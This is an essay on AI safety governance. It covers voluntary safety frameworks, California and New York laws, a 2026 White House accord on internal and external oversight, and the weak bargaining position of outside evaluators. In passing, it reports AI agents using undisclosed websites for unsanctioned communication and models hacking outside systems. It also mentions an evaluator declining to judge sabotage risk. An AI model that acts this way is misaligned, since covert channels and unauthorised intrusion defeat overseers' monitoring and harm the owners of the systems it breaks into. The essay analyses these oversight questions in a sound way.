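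OpenAI also endorsed four California bills. Two of them, SB 813 and AB 1405, set up a framework for independent evaluation and audits, and Newsom signed both that day. The other two covered screening for AI-enabled biological threats and protecting children from chatbots. OpenAI acknowledged that it had previously declined to endorse some of the bills and said it had reconsidered after the recent jump in capabilities. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that OpenAI had lobbied against some of them.

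This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the charge, that companies use voluntary policies to avoid legislation. But OpenAI's support came three years after the first RSP and within two months of the Hugging Face break-in. In the same week, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unsanctioned communication. Researchers had prepared many of the ideas OpenAI supported, but the incidents probably explain the timing.

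Critics close to the White House suspect a different kind of capture. According to NDTV, they argue that companies such as OpenAI want rules that protect their dominance and raise smaller competitors' costs. OpenAI had already addressed part of this criticism by asking that the rules apply only to the handful of companies building the most powerful models and exempt open models. Rules with those limits would put most of the costs on OpenAI and its largest competitors, although the limits could change before a bill passed.

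#### Legislation

Under California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. The law also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* now lists support for both laws and for Illinois's SB 315, and says all three emphasise transparency and public reporting on evaluations of catastrophic risk.

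This is close to what METR hoped for in 2023, when it described RSPs as a testbed for regulation. Two years later, a voluntary document had become a legal duty in the state where most American frontier developers are based. Lawmakers had used the format even earlier, in SB 1047, which also relied on written safety protocols. California's legislature passed two bills on the subject in two years, which it would hardly have done if companies' frameworks had persuaded lawmakers that they could wait.

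However, under SB 53 each company still writes the framework it has to follow and chooses its own thresholds. Campos had warned that governments would adopt the format without asking what risk was acceptable, and in that respect he was right too. California has mostly asked companies to meet the standards they set for themselves and to tell the public how, although METR had predicted that outsiders would probably seek higher ones.

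Outside evaluation has made less progress. Three weeks after Newsom signed the two audit bills, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that no law yet required outside evaluation. California therefore seems to have set up a system for audits without requiring frontier developers to use it.

#### Strength of commitments and unwelcome findings

The critics' case is strongest on the strength of commitments. In early 2026, Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause, and an employee who led the rewrite accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had made a binding commitment. For more than two years, then, the company benefited from being seen as more firmly committed than it thought it was. Campos had asked for evidence that any industry had raised its ambitions within five years of adopting voluntary rules. He could think of aviation,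 but its progress took decades and many crashes. OpenAI's new monitoring and training rules also came after an accident.

METR publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports, and a company that wanted only a respectable name on its reports would probably have chosen a more agreeable reviewer. But Anthropic also redacted much of METR's evidence, and developers can ignore internal warnings too. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

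### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It fits on one page. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* describes its four layers of oversight:

- Each company sets up internal controls to monitor its models in training and use, covering cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats.
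- An internal team checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls and monitoring.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the outsiders.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the companies must stop their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. The accord doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method, and the companies will develop the standards themselves at regular meetings.

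The structure resembles Schuett's proposal for internal audit, though the accord's drafters could also have borrowed it from banks. Either way, reforms that researchers had wanted as a check on companies became part of a voluntary agreement that nobody can enforce.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters, "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing." NPR took it as a sign that the government would not regulate for now. His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Dario Amodei, who had just signed the accord for Anthropic, called it only "a start", according to Basu. The accord leaves open the possibility of writing its measures into law later.

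This accord is the clearest case of research legitimizing self-regulation. The federal government responded to a series of alarming failures with outside evaluators, internal oversight and no legal duties, and the president praised the result as self-policing. It's much less clear that the research prevented a law. Trump said the same day that the country should not "stifle" AI, and Congress had struggled for years to pass rules for the technology industry. Without the researchers' ideas, he would probably have signed a vaguer accord or none. The accord may still make a later law harder to pass, because opponents can ask for time to see whether it works.

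### Why both effects can happen at once

In September 2026, California passed laws on how to organise independent evaluation, and twenty days later the White House presented it as something companies would arrange for themselves. Researchers can't control how politicians use their work, and the same proposal can help both supporters and opponents of regulation.

OpenAI did something similar by itself when it signed the voluntary accord less than three weeks after saying that voluntary commitments weren't enough. The two positions are compatible, since a company can follow voluntary rules while it waits for a law. But lawmakers can use the statement to argue for legislation or the signature to argue against it.

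Whether the research helps overall depends on how much safer voluntary policies make companies and how much they change the chance of a good law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without voluntary policies there is a 40% chance of a law that would halve the risk. The expected risk is then 80% of its original level. Now suppose that voluntary policies cut the risk by 10% straight away but change the chance of the law to p. The expected risk becomes:

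0.9 × (1 − 0.5p)

This equals 0.80 when p is about 0.22, so the policies would be worth having unless they reduced the chance of a law from 40% to below 22%, which would be a very large political effect. But if they cut the risk by only 2%, the break-even chance is about 37%, and a slight delay in lawmaking would make them harmful.

Christiano and Campos can be read as disagreeing about both how much RSPs would reduce risk and how they would affect the chance of regulation. Christiano thought that a very good RSP might reduce risk tenfold and that RSPs would make regulation more likely. Campos thought that companies would publish weak RSPs and that these would satisfy lawmakers. In California, frameworks at least don't seem to have stopped legislation, but the weakening of commitments suggests that the direct benefit was smaller than Christiano hoped. The federal record is harder to interpret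 because hardly anyone expected a strong federal law.

### What would make the research harder to misuse?

The balance between the two effects depends partly on the terms on which researchers work. Independent funding is the most obvious safeguard, but it isn't enough. NPR reports that even METR, which refuses payment from AI companies, has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing power gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. Many researchers would find access to a frontier model harder to give up than a grant.

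The freedom to publish may matter more, because it lets readers judge how much an evaluation is worth. SecureBio tested OpenAI's Astra for biological risks before its release. OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days, but it received four. Under AEF-1, the evaluators' checklist, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and disclosed all of this. If OpenAI had merely announced that SecureBio had tested the model, people would have assumed the test was more thorough.

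SecureBio's experience seems fairly common. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that developers often give outside evaluators only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, and he expected this to get worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

An evaluator can refuse bad terms, but it then loses its access, and the developer loses very little because it can release the model anyway or invite a less demanding evaluator. The public also loses whatever the evaluator would have found, and even four days of testing by biosecurity experts is better than nothing. No leading evaluator appears to have publicly ended its work with a developer over the terms.

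A legal duty would change that calculation. If a law required 20 business days of outside testing before release, an evaluator who refused to sign off after four could delay a launch. Kokotajlo therefore wants the law to require evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Until then, evaluators could agree on minimum terms that all of them would insist on. AEF-1 is a step toward such an agreement, though SecureBio still went ahead with a fifth of the recommended time.

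Short of walking away, an evaluator can do the work but refuse to draw conclusions that its access doesn't support, as METR did when it declined to assess whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max might sabotage OpenAI. This maintains the relationship and denies the company a reassuring verdict, but only if the company can't stop the evaluator from publishing the refusal.

### Harms in products that people already use

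Another criticism is that researchers who work closely with frontier developers end up studying the risks those companies prefer to discuss. A company can sound responsible by talking about future bioweapons, but if it studied whether its chatbot makes teenagers dependent, the results might be used against the company in court and might lead it to change a profitable product.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* provides some evidence for this. It covers work by five AI companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. The researchers classed 1,178 of 9,439 papers on generative AI as dealing with safety or reliability. They searched the titles and abstracts of all 9,439 for subjects that matter once people are using a product, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. After adjusting for shared authorship, they found that only 4% of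 the companies' papers covered any of these subjects, compared with 6% of the universities'.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 15 | 7 |

The universities published just over twice as many papers as the companies overall, but more than six times as many on misinformation. None of the papers on behaviour covered addiction or people forming relationships with chatbots, although families had already sued Character.ai over bots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. The companies increasingly focused on training models to behave well and testing them before release.

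But the difference between 4% and 6% is small. If commercial pressure were the whole explanation, university researchers should have done much better. They may have neglected these harms partly because only the companies have data on how millions of people use their products. The study also attributes the neglect to a philosophy, spread from the companies to the universities, that gives priority to unlikely but catastrophic risks. That may be true, but counting papers can't show it. A keyword search also misses any paper that describes the problem in different words.

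The study can't show much about governance researchers, because it left out nonprofits such as METR and the Centre for the Governance of AI and counted mostly technical work. The policies these researchers helped design are better evidence. Safety frameworks mostly cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI's first framework included persuasion, but in 2025 the company removed it from the risks the framework tracks. The final EU code dropped large-scale discrimination from its compulsory list of risks. Researchers can reasonably prioritize catastrophes, which might kill far more people, but a safety framework doesn't show that a company's products are safe in general. A company that advertises its framework has little reason to correct anyone who thinks it does.

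Lawmakers have been dealing with some of these harms separately. One of the California bills that OpenAI endorsed in September 2026 was about protecting children from chatbots, and its case didn't depend on catastrophic risk. Researchers could contribute more if they could see what happens after models are released. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* proposes that companies give vetted academics limited, privacy-protected samples of their usage records, give accredited auditors deeper access under confidentiality agreements, and let regulators demand the rest. In return, companies and researchers would both get some legal protection. METR's embedded team at Anthropic has the broadest access any evaluator has obtained, but it can't see customer data. Customer privacy is a good reason for that rule, but it means the team can learn a lot about what Claude might do inside Anthropic and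 little about how it affects the people who use it.
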